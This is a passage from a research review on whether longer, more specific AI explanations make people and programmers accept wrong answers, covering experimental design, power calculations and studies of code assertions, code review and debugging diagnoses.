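| Right or wrong diagnosis | Length, specificity and style | How well readers discriminate |
| Short or long | The cause named and the evidence given | The effect of length |
| Specific or vague | The cause named and the length | The effect of specificity |
| Grounded or ungrounded | The cause named, length and specificity | Whether readers can tell from the text that the assistant looked |
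| With or without the means to run code | The whole text | Whether checking removes the effect of detail |

In a factorial design, five features with two versions each make 32 combinations, and every judgment helps estimate the effect of every feature. The design also shows how features interact, most importantly whether length or specificity raises acceptance of wrong diagnoses as much as acceptance of right ones.

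Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, used a smaller version of this design for factual questions. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. Each of 308 people saw all eight combinations, each on a different question. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) used the closest design with programmers, in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code stating a condition that must hold, such as that a returned list is in order. The researchers paired each of 26 short functions with a right and a wrong assertion, and showed each assertion with one of four kinds of comment or none, which gave 260 items. Each of 86 programmers received ten. The comments differed in how faithfully they described the assertion,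 so the experiment tested their quality more than their detail.

No reader should see the same bug twice, but each bug should appear equally often in every version. Otherwise the long explanations might happen to accompany the easier bugs. Steyvers and colleagues balanced their questions across explanation styles in this way.

### Adding length without adding evidence

An explanation's length is hard to vary on its own. Steyvers and colleagues obtained short explanations by asking the model to use as few words as possible, and long ones by setting no limit. With one model, the median lengths were 34 and 115 words. This comparison is realistic, but it doesn't isolate length, because the longer explanations could also contain more reasons, and a reader may be justified in giving weight to those.

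One solution is to lengthen an explanation with information the reader already has. The irrelevant neuroscience in earlier experiments mostly did this by redescribing the finding in terms of the brain, as *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* points out. For the nightly job, the long version could repeat the error message in words, define a race and restate the conclusion. Text with the form of a reason but no content is called "placebic", a term that *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) traces to the copying-machine experiment. Researchers can also change the wording more broadly. In *The Message or the Messenger*, mock jurors read either a more satisfying or a less satisfying version of an expert's explanation, with the same account of data collection, processing and conclusions. The more satisfying version led jurors to credit the expert with more expertise, and jurors who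 did so were more likely to reach a verdict in line with the testimony.

To test the effect of specificity, the two versions of an explanation need to be the same length. "Line 84 of `regional_totals.py` read the cache after its 30-second lifetime ran out" and "Part of the program read the cache after its short lifetime ran out" both have 13 words and describe the same cause. *Concreteness and abstraction in everyday explanation* similarly replaced particular details with abstract versions. People usually preferred the concrete explanations, but in one experiment, details that played no part in the cause made explanations less appealing. Added details may therefore make an explanation more appealing only if they seem connected to the bug.

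Researchers also have to decide whether the added details should be true. If the specific version of a wrong diagnosis names a line that doesn't exist, a reader can reject it after opening the file. The vague version has no such error to find, so comparing the two would mix the effect of detail with the effect of having more errors to catch. Using true details in both right and wrong diagnoses avoids this problem. It also resembles the nightly job, where the line number and cache lifetimes were correct.

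Wrong diagnoses can contain other clues that they are wrong. Kim and colleagues used the same wording to ask ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and why the wrong answer was correct. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of those for right answers did. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Short answers contain no such contradictions, so comparing them with long explanations would vary clues to error as well as length. Mistakes that agents made while investigating real bugs would be more natural material, but researchers would still have to check them for contradictions.

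To test the effect of grounding, researchers could have the same agent diagnose bugs with and without access to the code, match the diagnoses for length and specificity, and compare how often readers accept each kind. If readers accept both equally often, they can't tell from the prose whether the agent looked at the code. A grounded diagnosis can still be wrong, for example if the agent blames a crash on the cache because a log shows it emptying shortly before, when the two events are unrelated.

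The last contrast, running code, tests whether an explanation still persuades people when they can easily check it. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared programmers who continuously saw the values inside a running program with others who had to press a button to run it and read its output. All six failures to judge the AI's code properly came from the group with the button, though with 17 participants the difference wasn't statistically significant. One of these programmers chose code partly because of a comment incorrectly saying that it broke ties alphabetically. Since both groups could run code, a debugging experiment would need a stronger contrast, with one group only able to read it.

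### How many people it would take

Suppose short explanations give a false acceptance rate of 50%, and researchers want to detect a rise to 60%. They usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. A standard approximation gives the number of judgments of wrong diagnoses needed in each arm, the group that receives one version:

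> (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary, and the last term is the square of the difference to be detected. A slightly more exact formula gives about 390.

Each person can supply several of the 390 judgments, but several judgments from one person carry less information than the same number from different people, because some readers accept nearly everything. If each person judges five wrong diagnoses and the correlation between one person's judgments is 0.1, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4, to about 546, or 109 people per arm. Each person would also judge five right diagnoses, for a total of ten. Kaufman and colleagues also chose ten items, because participants in their pilot began to lose attention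 after that.

Small effects take many more people to detect. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 440 people per arm. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) had 25 people per condition, each judging four wrong answers. Under the same assumptions, an experiment of that size could reliably detect only a rise of about 22 percentage points or more.

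Showing that discrimination stays the same is even harder. With 109 people per arm, the 95% margin of error on the change in d′ in the invented experiment would be roughly ±0.26, half the size of d′. Reducing it to ±0.1 would take about 740 people per arm. A smaller experiment can show that acceptance rose, but if it finds no change in discrimination, that is weak evidence that there was none.

The calculation also assumes that the study includes enough different bugs. If it used only three, adding participants would make the results for those three more precise but provide little information about other bugs. Kim and colleagues and Kaufman and colleagues both used statistical models that allow for differences between items as well as between people.

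A related problem affects d′ for individual readers. If a reader accepts none of five wrong diagnoses, F is 0% and z(F) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of diagnoses, so F becomes 0.5 ÷ 6, or about 8%.

### Other explanations for a difference

Even a large experiment can mistake something else for an effect of detail. These are the usual confounds:

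- Layout often changes along with length. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, compared three levels of explanation with 34 participants. The fullest level also highlighted parts of the code and showed further text when the reader pointed at them, so its effect can't be put down to length alone. A fault in the shuffling also meant that sets of tasks weren't evenly paired with the three levels.
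- Long explanations take longer to read. Under a time limit, this leaves less time for checking, while without one it may keep the reader looking at the code for longer. Researchers should record reading and checking times separately.
- Participants' skill affects how much they depend on the explanation. Palod and colleagues chose high school graduates and difficult entrance-exam problems, so that people could follow an explanation but not verify the answer. This isolates persuasion well, but a developer who knows the code may respond differently.
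- Artificial error rates change what readers should do. Kim and colleagues and Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong. Palod and colleagues reason that if the AI were nearly always right, people who accepted everything would appear to judge well. But readers who expect a good assistant will look overconfident in such an experiment, and readers who notice the errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work. The error rate also changes the share of accepted diagnoses that are wrong. With H at 70% and F at 50%, this is 42% when half of all diagnoses are wrong and about 7% when a tenth are.
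- Trust questionnaires can't replace decisions. Besides the difference between trust and reliance, people may use a rating scale differently without changing what they believe, a possibility that *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* raises about its own results. Asking readers to accept or reject each diagnosis, and paying them for correct judgments as Palod and colleagues did, gives a more direct measure. Even then, a small bonus is a weak substitute for having to repair the nightly job again the next day.

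## Do longer explanations make people more confident in wrong answers?

Longer explanations seem to make people more confident in wrong answers, although the effect may level off after a few sentences. Outside programming, the evidence comes from experiments with exam questions, trivia, logic problems and route choices. Most participants couldn't easily check an answer, so they judged it largely by the text.

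### Varying the length directly

Steyvers and colleagues ran the most direct test. Of their 301 participants, 179 took part in an experiment that combined three lengths of explanation with three levels of stated certainty. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as physics and world history, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers picked both easy and hard questions for each model, so the models were right 50% to 63% of the time. Each participant saw 40 answers and estimated the chance that each was right.

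Answers with no explanation were about nine words long, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Short explanations added a brief reason. Their median length was 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, compared with 64 to 115 words for long explanations. For a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, one short explanation gave only the carts' equal final velocities as the reason. The long version added that their energies and momenta would differ because their masses did.

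People were more confident in answers with longer explanations. Steyvers and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit an effect than no effect, but not how large the effect is. The Bayes factor was 25 for long explanations over short ones, and more than 100 for short explanations over no explanation.

Long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the Bayes factor favoured no difference by about four to one. People were almost as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, so the extra confidence must have gone to wrong answers too. If the extra reasons in the long explanations had been informative, people should have judged the answers more accurately when they read them.

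Stated certainty had a more consistent effect than length. People's confidence rose as the wording changed from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". The Bayes factors for these steps were above 100 for each of the three models separately, whereas the evidence on length came from combining all three.

A few words of doubt might therefore offset the effect of a long explanation, if the assistant has some basis for the doubt. These models had a basis, since their internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations managed only 0.59 to 0.60, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable did no better than the rest. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at ratings where the stated certainty happened to match the internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from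 wrong ones.

Participants' own exam answers did not improve, because they knew too little to correct the answers they doubted. When they rejected a model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A developer who doubts a diagnosis is in a better position, because they can search the code and logs for another cause.

### A threshold or a steady rise?

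Maehigashi and Yamada (2025), in *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, tested a much wider range of lengths. Participants chose routes with the help of AI recommendations, which came with explanations in Japanese. In the first experiment, explanations raised trust and acceptance, but 300-character explanations worked no better than 100-character ones. The second experiment added explanations of 50 and 1,000 characters. People accepted more recommendations with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but acceptance did not differ significantly among 100, 300 and 1,000.

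The researchers conclude that there is a threshold at about 100 characters, or roughly 50 English words. The exact point is uncertain, since their results show a rise somewhere between 50 and 300 characters, or about 25 to 150 words.

This fits the results of Steyvers and colleagues fairly well. Their short explanations were under 50 words and their long ones over 50, so a threshold near that point would also produce the difference they found. A steady rise could explain their results too, but not why acceptance stayed about the same between 100 and 1,000 characters. More likely, the effect is strongest over the first few sentences and then flattens. The agent's diagnosis of the nightly job is 74 words long, so padding it to 300 might not make a developer much more likely to accept it.

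However, the two experiments measured different things. Choosing a route is a matter of preference, so Maehigashi and Yamada's experiment had no wrong answers for people to accept. Explanation length also affected acceptance but not trust ratings, so measuring trust alone would have missed the effect.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, report a third pattern, in which people caught the most errors in medium-length answers. They gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking questions, each with a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion from GPT-5. Eight of the answers were right and seven contained a planted error. People caught an estimated 25% of the errors in the shortest third of the answers, 54% in the middle third and 31% in the longest.

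These differences could easily come from the questions. The researchers sorted the 15 answers by length afterwards instead of writing short, medium and long versions of each one. This left only two or three wrong answers in each group on average, so a single obvious error in the middle group could have produced the peak. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 13% to 42% for short answers, 36% to 71% for medium ones and 17% to 49% for long ones.

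The errors were also unusual, because Friedman and colleagues changed only the conclusion and left the reasoning intact, so the wrong answers contradicted themselves. One participant noticed that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". A wrong diagnosis of a bug usually comes with reasoning that supports it, as the agent's account of the race does. The experiment is therefore weak evidence both against a levelling-off and for an ideal length.

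### Explanations, contradictions and sources

A related question is whether people accept more wrong answers when the AI gives any explanation at all. The table shows how often participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment gave the same answer as the AI when its answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
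|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Without help, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible. The differences between rows are more informative than the rates themselves.

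Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 5. The increase for wrong answers is uncertain, because its margin of error is about 6 points if every judgment is treated as independent. There was a larger difference between explanations that contradicted themselves and those that did not. Across the conditions with and without sources, people accepted about 73% of wrong answers with no explanation, 83% when the explanation was consistent and 70% when it contradicted itself.

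Only three questions had an inconsistent explanation, so part of this gap may come from the questions. Still, 19 participants wrote that they had disagreed with the AI because it contradicted itself, and several mentioned the explanation about Brazil's population. Readers can catch this kind of error without outside knowledge. In the nightly job, however, all the claims in the wrong diagnosis are consistent with each other.

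Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When the answer was wrong, 65% of participants wrote one after seeing only the answer, compared with 28% after also seeing an explanation. They rated the justification for wrong answers at 2.8 out of 7 without an explanation and 5.5 with one, and the ratings for right answers were almost the same. In debugging, a follow-up question may expose the mistake. For example, if the developer asked the agent where it had seen the two threads collide, an honest answer would be that it had not seen a collision.

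Sources alone led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But when Kim and colleagues added an explanation to the sources, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 68% to 77%, almost back to the level for answers with neither.

Although the links were real and relevant, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

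The kind of question may matter too. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked people to pick the more trustworthy of two AI answers, then showed them the same pair with added explanations and asked again. Naming the sources raised trust more than other kinds of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored sources on subjective questions. Their choices did not always match the quality of the answers. Debugging is technical, so a citation is likely to raise trust even if nobody opens it.

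### Feeling sure of what the model will do

An explanation can also make people overconfident about the assistant's behaviour. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

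With about 700 predictions in each phase, a two-point gain could easily be chance. The rise in confidence is much larger, but because the explanation always came second, some of that rise may come from practice or from a second look at the question.

The volunteers' comments suggest that some predictions improved because the explanation stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but that explanations sometimes included a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, which led a volunteer to predict wrongly that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. A developer could make the same mistake by reading a careful account of one bug and assuming the agent will investigate the next one the same way.

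### One-sided and two-sided explanations

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation for difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that generates a long passage of reasoning before it answers. Of the five groups, one saw only the answers, and the others also saw one of these:

- the full reasoning trace, which is the text the model generated before answering
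- a summary of the trace in under 250 words
- a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was right
- a two-sided explanation, with arguments that the answer was right and that it was wrong

The paper's abstract calls reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative". To test this description, we need the false acceptance rate for each group. It follows from precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accept. When half of all answers are wrong:

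> false acceptance rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For people who saw only the answers, this is 0.609 × 0.467 ÷ 0.533, or about 53%. The same calculation gives 58% for one-sided explanations, 55% for traces, 52% for summaries and 47% for two-sided explanations. Palod and colleagues also report these rates directly, with slightly different values. The table shows their reported rates and the d′ calculated from them.

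| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 0.16 | 47% |
| One-sided explanation | 74% | 58% | 0.44 | 44% |
| Full trace | 75% | 54% | 0.57 | 42% |
| Summary of trace | 66% | 51% | 0.39 | 44% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | 41% |

These figures don't fit the abstract's description well. People given traces accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, and their discrimination was the highest of any group. One-sided explanations come closer because they raised acceptance of both, but the increase was 14 points for right answers and only 4 for wrong ones.

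The confusion comes partly from the paper's measure of "false trust", which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust, but by this measure it was highest among people who saw no explanation. Compared with that group, people who saw one-sided explanations accepted more wrong answers, but they also accepted enough additional right ones to lower the share that were wrong.

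Most of the differences are also small compared with the noise. Each group made about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 14 points for wrong answers accepted and about 0.5 for d′. The experiment therefore can't establish that traces improved discrimination, or that one-sided explanations made people accept more wrong answers. The clearest differences from the answer-only group are increases of 14 and 15 points in right answers accepted, which barely exceed their margins of error of about 13 points.

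The paper's significance tests compare every other group with the two-sided group. None of them compares traces or one-sided explanations with the answer alone, although the abstract's claim depends on that comparison. Of the 12 tests on people's judgments, two had p-values below the usual 0.05:

- People with two-sided explanations judged more answers correctly than people who saw only the answer (60% compared with about 54%, p = 0.032).
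- They also accepted fewer wrong answers than people with one-sided explanations (47% compared with 58%, p = 0.017).

Running 12 tests makes a false positive more likely, and Palod and colleagues report no correction for this. The simplest correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.004. Neither result meets that threshold, or even the looser threshold of 0.0125 that comes from counting only the four tests for each outcome. The advantage of two-sided explanations is therefore promising but needs a larger experiment.

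The groups did differ in how helpful they found the explanations. After each answer, people said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They said yes for 83% of one-sided explanations, 72% of two-sided ones and 57% of traces, and the gaps between the two-sided group and the other two remain significant after the correction. But a different model had written the one-sided explanations after the fact, whereas the traces came from the model that gave the answers.

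People also judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful, getting 56% right compared with 67% when they didn't. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. They may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer, so this doesn't show that helpful traces mislead people. But it does suggest that developers of assistants shouldn't choose an explanation style by asking users which they find most helpful.

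The experiment gives little sign that length mattered at this scale. In the example that Palod and colleagues print, the trace is several times as long as the summary, but people accepted wrong answers at nearly the same rate with either. This is consistent with the effect leveling off, though the margin of error is also consistent with a moderate difference.

### When two sides are better than one

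Si, Goyal and colleagues tested two-sided explanations earlier, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). They asked five groups of 16 people to judge whether claims were true. One group had no help. Each of the other groups saw either GPT-3.5's verdict with an explanation, its arguments for both sides without a verdict, Wikipedia passages, or those passages with the verdict and explanation. The table shows how many claims four of these groups judged correctly when GPT-3.5's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

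| Help given | When the verdict was right | When the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Verdict with explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

A wrong explanation left people worse off than no help. Seeing both sides prevented this. Compared with the one-sided explanation, it raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points when the AI's verdict was wrong, but lowered it by 14 points when the verdict was right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, two-sided explanations are better overall only when the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 22% of the claims. A more accurate assistant would make the two-sided format harder to justify, unless accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, as it might be when a false diagnosis leads to missing sales in a company's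 accounts.

People's comments suggest that they chose the more convincing side in about 42% of cases, and that in 27% the two sides ended up supporting the same answer. GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side, which gave the answer away. A more capable model might argue well for both sides, which would remove this clue.

Arguments against an answer also need to be specific to that answer. In an example from Palod and colleagues, the case against a correct solution mostly listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting to divide by two, without finding any in the solution. An agent could write a list like that about any diagnosis. For the nightly job, a useful counterargument would be that a race condition should cause the crash on only some runs, and nobody has yet run the job a second time.

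The Wikipedia passages worked about as well as the two-sided explanations, but people needed 2.5 minutes per claim to read them, compared with one minute for GPT-3.5's explanation. Giving people both the passages and the explanation was not significantly better than giving them either alone. When the verdict was wrong, people given both judged 43% of claims correctly, compared with 54% for people given only the passages, although that difference could be due to chance.

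### What debugging has that these tasks lack

Debugging resembles these tasks most closely when the developer doesn't know the code. A developer reading a diagnosis of a bug in an unfamiliar library is much like a high school graduate reading a solution to a hard physics problem. Both can follow the argument and notice a contradiction, but can't tell from the text alone whether a plausible step is true.

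The largest difference between debugging and these experiments is that a developer can usually run code to check an answer. The experiments deliberately limited independent checking. Kim and colleagues asked people not to search the web themselves, and Steyvers and colleagues told people not to look up the trivia answers. In the nightly job, the developer can rerun the program and see whether it crashes on the same region, and the result doesn't depend on how well the agent argued for a race condition.

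People don't always check an answer when they can. Kim and colleagues' participants opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and opening a link is easier than reproducing a crash. A detailed diagnosis might reduce checking by developers further, just as explanations reduced follow-up questions. It might also increase checking, because it names files to open and commands to repeat.

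Checks in debugging are also harder to interpret than checks of factual answers. A good source usually gives the answer to a factual question directly, but a passing test may be unrelated to the cause of the bug, as the 41 tests in the nightly job were.

These experiments also don't isolate the effect of specificity. The longer explanations often contained more names, numbers and reasons, and none of the experiments made the text more exact while holding its length constant, so it is unclear whether "line 84" persuades a developer more than "part of the program" does or mainly gives the developer somewhere to look.

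## Do explanations lead programmers to accept more errors?

Programmers accept many errors in AI answers and code, but experiments have not clearly shown that explanations make them accept more. In the experiment with the clearest design, programmers approved about half of the wrong items, and explanatory comments did not significantly change their accuracy. In other experiments, explanations raised trust ratings or led programmers to use more of the AI's code, but the researchers didn't compare right advice with wrong advice. Little of this research is about diagnosing bugs.

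### Answers to programming questions

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir and colleagues gave 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. The sample included conceptual, how-to and debugging questions, some popular and some obscure. The researchers went through ChatGPT's answers sentence by sentence and compared them with accepted answers by human programmers. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers, and 77% were wordier than the human ones. An answer with an error could still be partly useful, and the 52% figure can't be applied to current assistants.

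Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They usually preferred the human answers, but chose ChatGPT's 35% of the time and overlooked its errors 39% of the time. When asked why they had preferred wrong answers, the programmers mentioned how comprehensive and well worded the answers were.

These comments suggest that detail hid some errors, but ChatGPT's answers were also more formal than the human ones and less negative in tone, and either difference could have made errors harder to notice. The 39% is a rough figure because there were only 12 participants.

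### Comments that explain code

AI assistants often explain the code they generate with comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, tested whether comments in code lead programmers to use more of it.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, 173 programmers first spent up to ten minutes trying to solve a JavaScript problem alone. They then received an AI-generated solution, with comments for some participants and without for others, which they could copy, borrow from or ignore. The researchers measured adoption by how similar each final program was to the AI's, rather than by self-report. Programmers who saw comments adopted more of the AI's code. This effect held at every level of expertise, although the researchers had expected comments to matter less to experts.

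The experiment varied the comments but not the correctness of the code, so this doesn't show that comments lead programmers to adopt errors. Comments may instead have helped people understand a solution worth using. Participants could also run their programs against ten hidden tests, which gave them some protection against a bad solution. The pilot is more worrying because many people copied the AI's solution without fully understanding the question. The researchers had not yet required them to attempt the problem alone.

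Kaufman and colleagues varied both the comment and the correctness of what it described. Their 86 programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, judged whether assertions were correct for short Python functions. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One function takes two lists and returns the elements they share, in order and without duplicates. A correct assertion for it looks like this, with the variables renamed:

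```
assert all(x in first and x in second for x in result) and result == sorted(set(result))
```

It requires every returned element to be in both lists, and the result to be sorted and free of duplicates. (An assertion counts as correct here if it never rejects a right result. This one would still accept some wrong results, such as an empty list.) The wrong assertion for the same function looks just as reasonable:

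```
assert result == sorted([x for x in first if x in second and result.count(x) == 1])
```

Suppose the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4. The function correctly returns a single 1. But the assertion requires the result to contain 1 twice, because the first list does, so it rejects the right answer. About 92% of the participants who saw the correct assertion recognised it as correct, while only 10% of those who saw the wrong one noticed the mistake, the largest gap for any function.

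Across all 26 functions, participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the wrong ones. These rates give a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about −0.3, so participants could somewhat distinguish correct assertions from wrong ones but leaned towards accepting. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was correct or wrong, and whether or not they judged it correctly. Experience with programming, Python or assertions did not predict accuracy.

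### What the comments changed

There were four kinds of comment. Exact comments described the assertion fully, under-specified comments left out a condition, over-specified comments added a condition, and incorrect comments left out one condition and added another.

For the correct assertion above, the under-specified comment described a sorted result made up of elements from both lists but left out the ban on duplicates. A programmer who relied on this comment might think the assertion had missed a requirement and wrongly reject it. If the comment for a wrong assertion left out the faulty condition, a programmer might accept the assertion because it would sound like a correct description of the function.

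Overall, even exact comments did not make programmers significantly more accurate, whether the assertion was right or wrong. Comments did slow them down, from an estimated 94 seconds per item to between 105 and 115 seconds.

The under-specified comments had two effects:

- They raised confidence to 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99 when there was no comment.
- They lowered accuracy compared with exact comments. Participants judged 54% of these items correctly, compared with 63% of items with no comment, though that second difference could easily be chance.

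The evidence that confidence rose (p = 0.005) is stronger than the evidence that accuracy fell (p = 0.037). Kaufman and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. If they had corrected for only the three comparisons between exact comments and the other kinds, the significance threshold would have been 0.017, and the loss of accuracy would not have been significant.

The failure to find an overall effect is not strong evidence that comments are harmless. If the experiment's roughly 720 judgments were spread evenly across conditions, only about 70 concerned a wrong assertion with no comment. The margin of error on a change in the false acceptance rate would then be about 13 percentage points, so comments could have raised the rate by ten points without the experiment detecting it.

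The results also aren't evidence that detail raises confidence. The comments that raised confidence contained less information than the exact ones, and the researchers report no such rise for comments that added a condition. A loose paraphrase may make code feel familiar without helping the reader test it. If so, short diagnoses would have the same problem, and trimming an explanation wouldn't fix it.

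### Why the wrong assertions passed

People spent an average of 123 seconds on wrong assertions they rejected and 97 seconds on wrong assertions they accepted. For correct assertions, the time hardly depended on their answer. Perhaps the extra time helped people find the error, or perhaps those who already suspected an error spent it confirming their suspicion.

Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud about five assertions each, to learn how they judged them. Many compared the assertion with the function's documentation part by part. This works well when the assertion omits a requirement, because part of the documentation then has no match, but badly when every requirement appears to be there and the logic combining them is wrong, as in the assertion that expects duplicates.

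A counterexample is a better test of such logic, because an assertion is wrong if a correct function fails it on even one input. Participants used a counterexample in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, but in 14 of those 18 they already thought it was wrong and used the counterexample to confirm this. People who thought an assertion looked right had less reason to search for one. Participants relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgments, and seven of those 12 were wrong. One participant, unable to find a problem, said, "I can't think of how I'm not right."

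A developer could check the diagnosis of the nightly job in the same incomplete way, by confirming its parts without looking for a counterexample, such as a crash on every run. If they find the diagnosis convincing, they have little reason to look for one.

### Explanations in code review

A pull request is a proposed change to a team's shared code, which another developer usually reviews before the team adds it. An AI assistant can recommend whether the reviewer should accept the change and give reasons. Gao and colleagues showed 34 people, about half of them professional developers, nine pull requests from an open-source collection of Python algorithms, each with a recommendation from GPT-4o. The table shows what participants saw, how much they said they trusted the system in a questionnaire, and how often their decision matched the AI's.

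| Explanation | What the reviewer saw | Average length | Trust (out of 5) | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accept or reject | No text | 3.41 | 66.67% |
| Partial | The recommendation and a list of reasons | 320 words | 3.77 | 89.22% |
| Full | The same, plus explanations attached to highlighted code | 793 words | 3.99 | 77.45% |

Trust rose with the amount of explanation, but agreement with the AI was highest with the partial explanation. After correction for multiple comparisons, only two differences were significant: trust was higher with the full explanation than with none, and people agreed with the AI more often with the partial explanation than with none.

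Gao and colleagues suggest that a detailed explanation gives reviewers more to question. Some participants' comments support this. Only people reading the full version wrote that they disagreed with the AI's reasoning or were unsure about it. One wrote, "The argumentation seems plausible to me, but the final decision contradicts it." The researchers add that such disagreement could be a sign of better-calibrated trust.

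In this experiment, however, disagreeing with the AI always counted as a mistake, because the researchers judged decisions by whether the project had accepted the change, and all nine recommendations matched what the project did. If the full explanations did make reviewers more critical, the extra criticism only led them to reject good advice. The results show how often reviewers accepted right answers under each kind of explanation, but not how often they would accept wrong ones. A list of reasons might have raised agreement with bad recommendations just as much.

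The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length either, because the full version also had highlighting and tasks were unevenly paired with levels of explanation. Many reviewers probably also skipped some of the longer text. Reading 793 words takes more than three minutes at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute, but reviews with the full version took 166 seconds on average, including the time spent on the code.

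Another code review experiment did include wrong advice, but it varied the code rather than the explanation. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code revision. The revision was right or wrong, the code was simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that complex code uses up attention and leaves people more dependent on the suggestion.

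A detailed diagnosis could have a similar effect if it takes a lot of attention to follow, or the opposite effect if it guides the reader through code that would otherwise be hard to understand. The experiment doesn't show which is true, because a complex program and a long explanation make different demands on a reader.

### What reviewers say about AI code

Many developers say they are wary of AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 pull requests written largely by AI. Each person answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes.

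About 65% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, 24% trusted both equally and 11% trusted the AI's more. Some 61% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written change. When part of a change is probably fine but they can't verify it in time, 44% said they would block approval of an AI-written change until someone resolved the question, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

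Respondents also described different standards of evidence for approving a change. The table shows what most often convinced them that they had checked enough.

| Basis for approval | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41% | 24% |
| The reviewer's own reasoning through the critical cases | 29% | 55% |
| An explanation from the person responsible | 16% | 9% |

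For AI-written changes, the explanation could also be the pull request description. The fall in reliance on explanations was not statistically significant after correction, but few respondents regarded them as sufficient in either case. Of the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 25 mentioned weak or misleading evidence from the AI, such as shallow tests or overconfident descriptions. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

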